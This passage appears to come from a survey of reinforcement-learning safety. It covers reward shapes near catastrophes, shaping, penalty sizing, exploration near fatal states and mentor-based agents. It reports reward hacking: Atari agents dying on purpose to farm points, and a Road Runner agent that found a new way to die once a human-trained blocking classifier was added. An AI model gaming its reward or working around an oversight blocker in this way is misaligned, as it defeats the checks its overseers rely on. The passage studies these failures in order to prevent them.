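Forgetting and churn can explain why an agent's estimates change, but not why the agents in Adventure Seeker kept arriving at the same bad policy of moving right in every state. Lipton and colleagues attributed the relapses to function approximation and forgetting, but they also observed that the shape of a reward can hide a nearby catastrophe. In Adventure Seeker, the reward increases with height right up to the edge.

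### A slope that ends in a cliff

Moving right is better over most of the hill, but only ever by a small margin. The table gives rough margins between the two actions for an agent that follows the best threshold afterwards, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Position | Better action | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Right | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | Right | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | Right | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | Right | 0.1 |
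| 0.97 | Left | 2 to 3 |
| 0.99 | Left | 47 |

Suppose a network could store only one preference for the whole upper half of the hill and fitted it to the average margin in its data. It would move left if more than about 1% of the data came from positions near 0.99, and right otherwise. Real networks make finer distinctions, but where a network fails to separate the edge from the rest of the hill, the many small margins in favour of moving right can outweigh the few large ones against it, especially once the data no longer includes the falls.

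An agent that already has the best threshold complicates this account. It spends nearly all its time within a few hundredths of 0.95, where the two actions have almost the same value. If a smooth network extended this pattern to the edge, it would give the actions nearly equal values there too, even though they actually differ by 47 points. Ordinary churn could then make either action greedy.

A more cautious agent that hovers around 0.85 gains by climbing. Each extra hundredth of height adds about 1 point to its return, and falls remain too rare to cancel that gain until it is close to 0.95. Its experience therefore favours a higher threshold. The slope of the reward explains why the estimates would drift in one particular direction, which forgetting alone does not.

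Agents can also relapse when rewards don't rise toward the fatal state. Cart-Pole gives 1 point per step wherever the pole is, and the Pong agent in *Trial without Error* had nothing to gain from moving its paddle to the bottom of the screen. Rising rewards may have more effect on which mistake an agent returns to than on whether it relapses.

Lipton and colleagues give two examples of tasks where the reward rises until just before a catastrophe. A robot barber might get better feedback for a closer shave, which encourages closer contact at a steeper angle, and going slightly past the best shave is catastrophic. A car might earn more for travelling faster. The car in the earlier example needs about 14 metres to stop at 50 km/h and about 20 metres at 60 km/h. If the reward is proportional to speed, this change raises the reward by 20% and the stopping distance by 44%, but the agent gets no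 feedback about the stopping distance until someone steps into the road.

If the reward on the hill rose to a peak at 0.8 and then fell at the same rate, the agent would hover around 0.8. Whenever noise carried it past the peak, it would earn less and learn to turn back. It would therefore keep getting evidence for moving left without having to fall, whereas in the original game the risk of falling is the only reason to move left. A network that extended the pattern beyond the peak would also favour the safe action there. The drawback is that the agent would settle about 16% lower than it could. For the car, the equivalent would be a reward for staying close to a suitable speed.

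Nobody appears to have tested this version. It would probably help but not solve the problem completely, since the Cart-Pole policies of Wissmann and colleagues started failing again even though the reward fell before failure.

### Task rewards, potentials and penalties

The slope in Adventure Seeker is part of the task, because the player is supposed to seek height. Reward shaping adds terms to the task reward to guide learning, though the two can be hard to distinguish in practice. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and judged that 13 used shaping. The added rewards favoured behaviour such as passing other vehicles, staying near the centre of the lane and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

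A harmless-looking bonus can change the best policy. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. If someone adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forwards earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes back and forth, and it earns more by circling forever than by arriving. This happened in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

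Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these terms cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on arriving in s′ and loses Φ(s′) on the next move, which discounting reduces to the same amount. If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, all that remains is −Φ(s) for the state where the agent started. The optimal Q-function therefore changes to

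Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any given state, every action loses the same amount, so the best action and the action gap stay the same. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal also takes away 3 for each move back.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term may make a worse policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

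Potentials can make a task easier to learn. Klassen points out that if Φ equals the true optimal value of each state, the optimal value becomes zero everywhere. In Adventure Seeker, the network would then have to learn only the margins in the table above, rather than those margins plus values between 75 and 95. A fall from 0.99 would bring an immediate reward of about −91, because the agent would lose the potential of the state it fell from. But the network would still need data from the edge to learn the 47-point margin there.

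Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with Q-values taken from the potential. A potential that is low near a cliff therefore has the same effect as low initial Q-values there, which may prevent some early falls but add no lasting deterrent.

A penalty for entering danger does change the best policy, often deliberately. If Adventure Seeker subtracted 0.1 points for every step above 0.9, the penalty would outweigh the reward for extra height, and the best threshold would drop below 0.9, where falls are extremely rare. The fear penalty that Lipton and colleagues proposed is a penalty of this kind. Robot designers also tend to accept such changes. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, most successful uses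 of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping without Ng and colleagues' guarantee.

### Rewards that make dying pay

In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird earns points by eating seed while a coyote chases it. Agents learn to let the coyote kill them at a precise moment on the first level, because they then replay part of that level and earn more than they would on the second, which takes a long time to master.

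In *Trial without Error*, the experimenters counted every death on the first level as a catastrophe and trained a classifier to block the moves that led to one. The usual trick stopped working, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The classifier had presumably been trained on too few examples like this, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The experimenters then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

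The agent's score distinguished this exploit from its other failures. Before the agent found the new trick, its death rate had spiked several times, and its score had dropped each time, so those deaths were plain mistakes. After it found the trick, it died often but still scored well.

In Road Runner, dying is only a local optimum. An agent that mastered the second level would earn more by staying alive, but the agent settles on dying because small changes to its policy all lower the score. Replaying old failures would not help, since the agent has correctly learned what its deaths are worth under its current policy.

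TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* describes another agent that kept luring an enemy to its death. The agent lost a life each time, but the kill earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Designers can also make dying attractive by penalizing each step. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the agent loses 1 point per step, an unsafe exit is one step away and the goal is two steps away. The agent loses 1 point by taking the exit and 2 by reaching the goal, so the best policy is to take the exit. Reaching the goal becomes the best policy only if the reward for the exit is below −2. If the last step to the goal succeeded one time in ten, the agent would lose 11 points on average on the safe route, and the designer would need a correspondingly larger penalty for the exit.

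The cliff grid described earlier has the same weakness if a fall ends the episode. The agent loses 100 points for a fall and 1 point for each step, so if it is more than 100 steps from the goal, it loses fewer points by jumping. When rewards are positive, the agent has some reason to avoid dying even without a penalty.

### How large a penalty must be

One way to judge a penalty is to calculate the break-even risk, which was one in eleven for the gold at the edge of the windy cliff. Knox and colleagues recommend comparing it with the risk people would accept. Most of the driving rewards they tested failed this check.

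In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) worked out how the penalty must grow as accidents become rarer. In their setup, an episode scores between −1 and 1 if there is no accident and −r if there is. Accidents that happen with probability p lower the average score by about p × r. When this product is tiny, the agent may do best by driving recklessly. To keep the probability of an accident at or below p, the designer needs r to be much larger than 1/p.

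Suppose a completed overtaking manoeuvre scores 1 and an abandoned one −1. A cautious policy completes 90% of them and averages 0.8. A reckless policy completes 95% and averages 0.9, but causes one extra accident per billion attempts. The cautious policy has the higher expected reward only if the accident penalty, r, exceeds 100 million. The rule of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues requires r to be more than a billion, which would also cover cases where reckless driving gains more reward.

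In a deterministic environment, the penalty can be much smaller, because the agent can avoid failure completely. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that a finite penalty is always enough there, provided that every dead-end leads to failure within some maximum number of steps T. Their formula for a sufficient penalty is

[ R_D (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

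R_D is the highest reward in any dead-end. R_out is the highest reward for a step that leads to a dead-end or failure, R_in is the lowest reward for a step that leads to a safe state, and V_min is the lowest value of any safe state. The terms in the square brackets compare the most an agent could gain on its way to failure with the least it could get by staying safe. The formula divides by γ^T because the agent may not receive the penalty until T steps later. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 10 steps multiplies the penalty by about 3, and a delay of 50 steps by about 190.

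It therefore helps to penalise failure as early as possible. If a robot falls off a shelf and breaks on the floor, the designer should penalise it for leaving the shelf. In the fatal version of Young and Sutton's example, delaying the penalty by one step turned repeated relapse into permanent collapse.

Massiani and colleagues also show that the penalty needed for safety depends on the task reward. They calculated exact values for a satellite that has to stay at a target height, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite earned 1 point only while at rest at the target, any penalty above zero made the best policy safe. When it earned 1 point anywhere near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be at least 111. This reward also went to satellites that were moving too fast to save. A third reward subtracted points for high speed and fuel use, which made some safe states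 unattractive, and the required penalty rose to 136. A designer who gives no reward in states where failure is unavoidable may need only a very small penalty.

The *ROSARL* paper covers random environments. It considers tasks without discounting in which every episode ends in a safe or an unsafe state, and replaces the reward for unsafe endings with anything below

min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) D / C }

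R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the longest average time to finish, from any state, under any policy that is sure to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, there is a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. If all actions lead to nearly the same risks, C is close to zero and the penalty becomes very large. In the example with the unsafe exit, D is 2, C is 1 and the formula gives −2, as it should.

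Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the best policy then minimises the chance of an unsafe ending. They also claim in their theorem that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong. If the goal in their example gave a reward of 100, the agent would go there without any penalty, but the formula would still give a penalty of −202. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that works for any task rewards within the given range.

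Since D and C are hard to measure, their program estimates the penalty while the agent learns, using the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates so far. In a task where a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, this greatly reduced failures compared with an ordinary policy-learning algorithm and two methods that limit a separate safety cost, though returns were lower. In a small grid with lava, the experimenters also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5 points. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning.

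The method might work badly with DQN. The program permanently stores its highest estimate, so a single bad overestimate would inflate the penalty for the rest of training. In experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, DQN-like agents often produced estimates above a million.

### Why a large penalty can still fail

All these results describe the best policy, which a learning agent may fail to find or keep. In Adventure Seeker, a penalty for falling makes the best policy more cautious but can't prevent falls completely. These are approximate figures for a discount factor of 0.99:

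| Penalty for a fall | Best threshold | Steps per fall | Falls in a buffer of a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 220,000 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 200 million | usually none |

The largest penalty reduces the agent's reward by only about 5%. But the better the penalty works, the fewer examples of falls remain in the training data to keep the network from forgetting them. If forgetting causes the relapses, raising the penalty strengthens the effect of each fall on training but doesn't remove the cause.

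The proof by Massiani and colleagues also assumes that the values of safe states and dead-ends are independent. They are not independent in a neural network, and the paper leaves open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. The fatal version of Young and Sutton's example suggests that no finite penalty can be enough in some cases, because one round of safe behaviour in that example erased a penalty of any size.

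Penalties for rare accidents also make the agent's score extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive this from the definition of variance, the average of the squared score minus the square of the average score. Accidents alone contribute p × r² to the average square, and the average score is at most pr + (1 − p) in size, so

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When accidents are rare and the penalty r is well above 1/p, the variance of the score is roughly pr². If p is one in a billion and r is 10 billion, the standard deviation is about 316,000, although nearly every episode scores between −1 and 1. Estimating the average score to within 0.1 by simple sampling would take around 10 trillion episodes. The agent would need a billion episodes on average just to see one accident.

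Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly according to the scores of whole episodes, suffer most from this. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline is then just as hard to estimate. Q-learning partly escapes the problem. If driving at a pedestrian always causes a crash, the target for that action is the same every time, and the maximum in the update rule keeps that target out of the values of earlier states. The noise returns when an action is usually safe but occasionally fatal. Moving right at 0.95 in Adventure Seeker causes a fall about three times in 100,000, so a million-point penalty would be absent from most samples but would dominate the few that included it.

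DQN's developers avoided such extremes by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. Clipping also reduces a penalty of a million to 1. If a fatal mistake ends the episode, the agent still loses its future rewards, which are worth about 100 to an agent earning 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99. The clipped penalty adds only 1% to that loss. If the episode continues, as in the Space Invaders experiment in *Trial without Error*, one extra hit on an enemy can offset the penalty for the catastrophe.

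Dividing all the rewards by the same large number would preserve their proportions, but the ordinary ones might become too small to learn from. If a penalty of 10 billion were scaled down to 1, an ordinary reward of 1 would become a ten-billionth. Near a value of 1, this is less than the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers most networks use. *Trial without Error* mentions methods for learning values of very different sizes, but warns that deep reinforcement learning may still struggle with extreme outliers.

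Their results are the best direct evidence that a large penalty is not enough. In Road Runner, they used A3C without clipping and set the penalty 15,000 points above the best return that the agents achieved, so an agent could no longer gain by dying to replay the easy level. Agents that received the penalty but had no blocker still got stuck at unpredictable times with policies that killed them quickly and led to huge negative scores.

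Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety rules should stay outside the learning process. In their design for a self-driving car, the learned part chooses only goals, such as a speed, a position on the road and which cars to give way to. A separate planner, which does not learn, turns these goals into a path and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another car's predicted position. They used proprietary software to demonstrate the design on a busy merge and did not compare it with other methods. Further training can still make the learned part choose bad goals, but it can't erase the rules in the planner. The car's safety depends on whether those rules cover the situation and whether the planner predicts the other cars correctly.

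## Exploration near fatal states

An agent can learn from a penalty only if its data include the actions that incur the penalty, and it normally gets those data by exploring. An agent that keeps exploring near a fatal state will sometimes die, but if it stops, the evidence that the state is fatal gradually disappears from its training data.

### The cliff-walking task

The cliff grid from the first section comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. In the version used in lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2021), every move goes in the direction the agent selects, and a fall subtracts 100 points and sends the agent back to the start. With epsilon at 0.1, the agent has a 22% chance of falling over ten steps along the edge, which lowers its score by an average of about 29 points per completed trip.

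Walking one row further back adds two steps and lowers the score by 2 points. The agent then falls only if it makes two bad random moves in close succession, which happens on about 0.6% of trips. Q-learning still learns the path along the edge, because its target leaves out the agent's random moves. SARSA's target includes them, so it learns the detour. The textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning* gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. Passing close to the stairs may be the best route, but it is dangerous for a robot that sometimes moves at random.

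SARSA takes the detour away from the cliff only while random moves are frequent enough. With exact values, the edge becomes the better route once epsilon drops below about 0.75%, because the expected penalty from falling is then smaller than the penalty for two extra steps. At an epsilon of 1%, an agent on the detour has about a 0.02% chance of falling on the stretch beside the cliff. At 0.7%, the agent walks along the edge and the chance is 1.7%. Slowly reducing exploration could therefore cause an agent that had been avoiding the cliff to return to it and start falling again, without any forgetting. The chance of falling then shrinks to zero as epsilon approaches zero.

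### When exploration stops

A tabular Q-learner with correct values is safe once epsilon reaches zero. A network that keeps training may not stay safe, because its estimate of the value of stepping off the edge can drift when there are no new falls to correct it.

The table shows the trade-off for an agent whose buffer contains only its recent steps along the edge.

| Epsilon | Falls per million steps | Batches of 32 that include a fall |
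|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25,000 | more than half |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 1 in 125 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

Reducing epsilon lowers the rate of deaths from exploration, but it equally lowers the rate of experiences that remind the agent which actions are fatal. In the fatal version of Young and Sutton's example, this was enough to make the agent's greedy choices fatal again. Setting epsilon to zero doesn't fully stop exploration, because policy churn keeps changing the greedy action.

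The Pong experiment in *Trial without Error* comes closest to a direct test. Even an agent that never explored at random attempted catastrophes as long as it kept learning. That agent was an actor-critic, but the result suggests that developers who turn off exploration should consider turning off learning too, though an agent that has stopped learning can't improve or adapt to changes in its environment.

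Agents can also become too cautious. Uber describes an example from the Atari game Pitfall in its account of Go-Explore, an exploration method. Many actions in the game lead to small penalties, such as for hitting an enemy, and the treasures are hard to reach, so most algorithms learn not to move and score zero or lower. Researchers often add an exploration bonus to get agents moving.

### Novelty bonuses and danger

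A simple novelty bonus gives the agent 1/√n for entering a state that it has visited n times. Suppose an agent has fallen off a cliff 100 times and taken the safe path a million times. The bonus is then 0.1 for falling and 0.001 for the path. If the agent now avoids the cliff, the bonus for falling stays at 0.1 while the bonus for the path keeps shrinking, so the cliff becomes more attractive relative to the path.

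Permanent counts limit this attraction. If the designer multiplies the bonus by 10 and the penalty for a fall is 1 point, the bonus exceeds the penalty only for about the first 100 falls. But counts help little when the agent rarely sees the same screen twice.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the count with a prediction error. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its output on the screens the agent sees. The error tends to be larger on unfamiliar screens, so it can serve as the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly obstacles and distant rewards, the bonus raised the average score of the actor-critic algorithm PPO from about 2,500 to 8,150.

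This kind of bonus might lack the limit that permanent counts provide. If the agent stayed away from a cliff for long enough, the second network could forget how to predict the output there. The prediction error would then rise, increasing the bonus for going back. Burda and colleagues did not test for this.

Burda and colleagues found that their agents were drawn to danger. In one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, peaks in the exploration bonus coincided with four lost lives and eight narrow escapes from enemies. Agents that had collected all the rewards they could reliably get often went on to interact with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall and suggest that such states may stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare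 in the agent's experience.

These observations of behaviour don't include a count of deaths or an experiment that varied how rare the dangerous states were. An agent that jumps over a skull and lands safely has entered a danger state but not a catastrophe. It could be seeking narrow escapes and dying only when it misjudges one.

The experimenters had also reduced the penalty for dying. Death still cut off future rewards from the game score, but the novelty reward continued into the next game. They compare the agent to a player trying a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. The player might be too cautious to try if a game over ended all future discoveries, but it only means playing the first part again. In tests with the novelty reward alone, agents found more rooms when it continued after death. The experimenters didn't do the same for the score, because an agent could then collect a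 reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

Other experiments from the same year suggest that curiosity can keep agents alive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with no score and no signal that an episode had ended. Their only reward was their own error in predicting what would happen next. The agents avoided dying because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life resets the bricks to their starting pattern, so the agent tries to keep the ball in play.

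Both effects could occur in the same agent at different times. Suppose new territory gives a novelty reward of 0.5 per step, the start of the game gives 0.1, and dying gives a single bonus of 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive is worth about 50 and dying about 15. Once the agent has explored everything it can reach, the rest of the game may also give only 0.1 per step, so staying alive is worth about 10 while dying is still worth about 15. This would fit the behavior seen in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents began playing with dangerous objects after they had collected all the rewards they knew how to get.

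The protection also depends on the agent restarting in a familiar place after it dies. If the program restarts it in a different place each time, dying could become interesting to the agent. Outside a simulator, a car that crashes doesn't return to a familiar starting point.

Random outcomes can make a novelty bonus permanent. When Burda and colleagues rewarded errors in predicting the next state in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could not reliably predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. The edge of a windy cliff would keep earning a bonus for the same reason, no matter how many falls the agent remembered. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the output it predicts is a fixed function of the screen.

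### The bridge effect and secure exploration

In some environments, nearly every action an agent could try is fatal. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues use the term "bridge effect" for many dead-ends combined with rewards that are far from the start. Two of them, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, defined it more precisely in a later patent application, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (2020). There, the effect occurs if an agent that moves at random is always more likely to enter a dead-end within a given number of steps than to reach a positive reward.

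Suppose an agent on a narrow bridge has four moves: one forward, one back and two over the side. If it moves at random, it will cross an 11-step bridge about once in 1.5 million attempts and a 15-step bridge about once in 300 million. In the version that Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested, an agent that steps off keeps falling for a random number of steps before the game ends. It can still choose actions during the fall, but none will save it. This makes it harder to learn which step was fatal.

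Fatemi and colleagues propose limiting how often the agent tries an action, depending on how dangerous the action is. They call an exploration policy secure if it chooses any action that leads to a dead-end with probability p at most 1 − p of the time. In their sepsis paper, they extend the condition to treatments that can cause immediate death. For example, if a treatment leads to death or a dead-end more than 80% of the time, doctors should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

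The agent doesn't know in advance which states are dead-ends, so it learns a second value function, q_e, alongside the usual one. This function uses the same undiscounted reward as the sepsis study, −1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. A policy η is secure if it satisfies

η(s, a) ≤ 1 + q_e(s, a)

for every state and action, where q_e has its optimal values. To see why, note that every dead-end has a value of −1 and no state has a value above 0. If an action leads to a dead-end with probability at least 1 − λ, its value is at most −(1 − λ), so the cap is at most λ.

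Because there is no discounting, a long fall does not weaken the penalty for the step that caused it.

A designer can apply this cap to any exploration method. The simplest version is the secure random walk, which chooses each action with probability proportional to 1 + q_e. If the estimates for four moves are −1, −1, −0.2 and 0, their probabilities are 0%, 0%, 44% and 56%. All the estimates start at 0, so the agent treats every action as safe until it has evidence to the contrary.

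On bridges of 11, 13 and 15 steps, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri compared the secure random walk with three ordinary ways of exploring: epsilon-greedy choice, choice weighted by estimated value, and a method based on visit counts. Ordinary Q-learning could need millions of episodes, whereas the secure random walk learned to cross a bridge of 25 steps in fewer than 3,000. Counting visits probably didn't help much because a new way to fall is as novel as a new step along the bridge.

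Fatemi and colleagues also adapted the method to deep networks and compared it with standard methods in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that is hard to explore at random. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that moves at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

A secure policy can still be dangerous. If an action leads to a dead-end half of the time, the policy may choose it half of the time, which gives a 25% chance per step of entering a dead-end through that action alone. The condition can also be impossible to meet. If there are only two actions and each has a 90% chance of leading to a dead-end, the condition caps the probability of choosing each at 10%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The secure random walk then chooses each action half of the time and exceeds both caps.

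The bridge experiments measured how fast agents learned to cross, not whether they later started falling again. A network could forget q_e just as it can forget the ordinary Q-function. If the estimate for a fatal action drifts from −1 towards 0, the cap rises and the agent starts trying the action again.

Fatemi and colleagues point out that deep networks tend to overestimate values, which in this case means missing some dead-ends. Their theory leaves some margin for error, because they prove that in a given task there is a gap between the values of actions that are certain to lead straight to a dead-end or a bad outcome and the values of all other actions. The agent can therefore rule out every action valued below a threshold, not only those estimated at exactly −1. In their toy navigation task, a threshold of −0.7 separated most states correctly even though training was not complete. With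 that threshold, the estimate for a fatal action could be almost 0.3 too high and the agent would still rule the action out.

### Exploring where recovery is still possible

An agent can explore close to a fatal state without dying if it always turns back in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) estimates the risk in each state assuming the agent will do its best to escape. An earlier recovery method, RRL, estimated the risk of continuing with the agent's current task policy. This can make a safe state look like a dead-end just because the agent has not yet learned to handle it.

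The method gives failure a penalty of 1 and discounts it by a factor γ for each step of delay. If every dead-end leads to failure within H steps, the lowest achievable penalty is at least γ^(H−1) in a dead-end and 0 in a safe state. With γ at 0.9 and H at 10, the penalty in a dead-end is at least about 0.39, so a threshold of 0.2, say, would separate dead-ends from safe states. The paper proves that this lets the agent explore a larger area than RRL without loss of safety.

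This could help with the dilemma, because an agent that keeps going to the edge and turning back keeps practising the safe action there. But it still gets no new examples of falling, so the guarantee depends on its risk estimates staying accurate.

Agents also need some knowledge of danger before they start. Without it, nobody can guarantee that even the first step is safe, as Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) note in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. They also warn against settling for a high probability of safety at each step. If the chance of a fatal mistake is one in a million per step, the chance of at least one mistake over a million steps is 63%.

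Their algorithm starts with a set of actions known to be safe and information about which situations are alike. They compare it to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. If the agent moves in the same way on both ropes, it can learn on the low one what would happen on the high one. They prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and still learns a policy close to the best safe one.

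The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the analogies are correct. A practice rope might also help a neural network that forgets, because the agent could keep falling off it without dying. A simulator that resembled the real environment closely enough might help in the same way.

### Agents that have to try everything

Exploration can also lead agents with perfect memory into disaster. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this happens to any agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in a very general class of environments.

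The guarantee, strong asymptotic optimality, requires that the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best achievable value shrink to zero with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can change over time, depend on everything that has happened so far, and contain inescapable traps. The best achievable value is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

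Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem assumes that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction.

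An event is accessible in this sense if the agent keeps getting into some recognisable situation where a fixed number of steps under some computable policy would cause the event with at least a probability p. The proof then has two parts:

1. The agent has to try every such policy infinitely often. Suppose it tried one only n times and then stopped. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal rewards forever after attempt n + 1. An agent that never made that attempt would fail to become optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.
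2. Each attempt at a policy that can destroy the agent succeeds with probability at least p. The chance of surviving k separate attempts is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which approaches zero. With p at 1%, the agent has at most a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts.

As a child, one author wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An agent with the guarantee would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

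Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average over time. Such an agent may still have opportunities to destroy itself, as long as they become so rare that their share of all steps has no positive lower limit.

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" calls an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom for that to be true. The word fits narrower events less well. If the event is falling off a particular cliff, a fence would make it inaccessible and leave the agent free to do almost everything else.

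This result holds even for agents that remember everything. The Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq, which each have one or other of these guarantees, all use Bayes' rule to learn from their full history. But even a complete record of 1,000 failures doesn't rule out an environment in which attempt 1,001 succeeds.

Cohen and colleagues' setting has no automatic restarts, but the first part of the proof also applies to an environment that returns the agent to the start after each fall. The agent would then jump off the cliff infinitely often, though perhaps less and less frequently. To an observer, this would look like perpetual catastrophe, but the agent would remember every fall and would be jumping to check whether anything had changed.

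The theorem doesn't predict how often a DQN will die, because DQN isn't guaranteed to become optimal in every possible environment. Epsilon-greedy exploration can easily miss things in such a general class of environments. For example, if epsilon is 1/t at step t, the agent may never learn about something it can observe only at increasingly rare intervals. Designers should avoid requiring optimality in every possible environment, since they can rule out many in advance, including any where the thousandth crash brings endless reward.

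An agent that gives up the guarantee can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always yields a reward of 0.5, and a risky one yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that. The agent assigns a 50% probability that the risky action will always yield 0 and a 25% probability that it yields 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the beginning is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it is at least 99% sure that the action will never yield 1. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying and won't discover a change that happens later, such as at step 200.

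### Mentors and asking for help

An agent can leave the dangerous part of exploration to someone who knows the environment. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to let a mentor choose the next action. When the mentor isn't choosing, Mentee takes the action that looks best according to its current beliefs.

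The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor provably falls to zero, and in the long run Mentee provably does at least as well as the mentor. The proof relies on Mentee starting with a finite amount of uncertainty about the environment and the mentor. If Mentee kept expecting to learn a substantial amount, it would keep deferring and would eventually gain more information than there was to gain.

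In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that penalized the agent 30 points per step forever. An agent without guidance would have only a 33% chance of getting through five such cells safely. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee had a higher average score than the mentor and the three agents that explored for themselves. It deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of its steps.

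Although Mentee explores safely, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs, if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Vanessa Kosoy had earlier studied a stricter agent, which takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. This rule works when the number of states is finite, but not in the more general environments that Mentee is designed for, where the same situation may never occur twice.

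A mentor has one advantage over the human overseer in *Trial without Error*, who had to recognise dangerous actions to block them. In a complex environment, a mentor may avoid a fatal sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, without realising that it is dangerous. If the overseer can recognise danger reliably, however, Cohen and colleagues think blocking is better because it interferes less with what the agent is doing.

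*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) addresses how much help an agent needs. In the paper's model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

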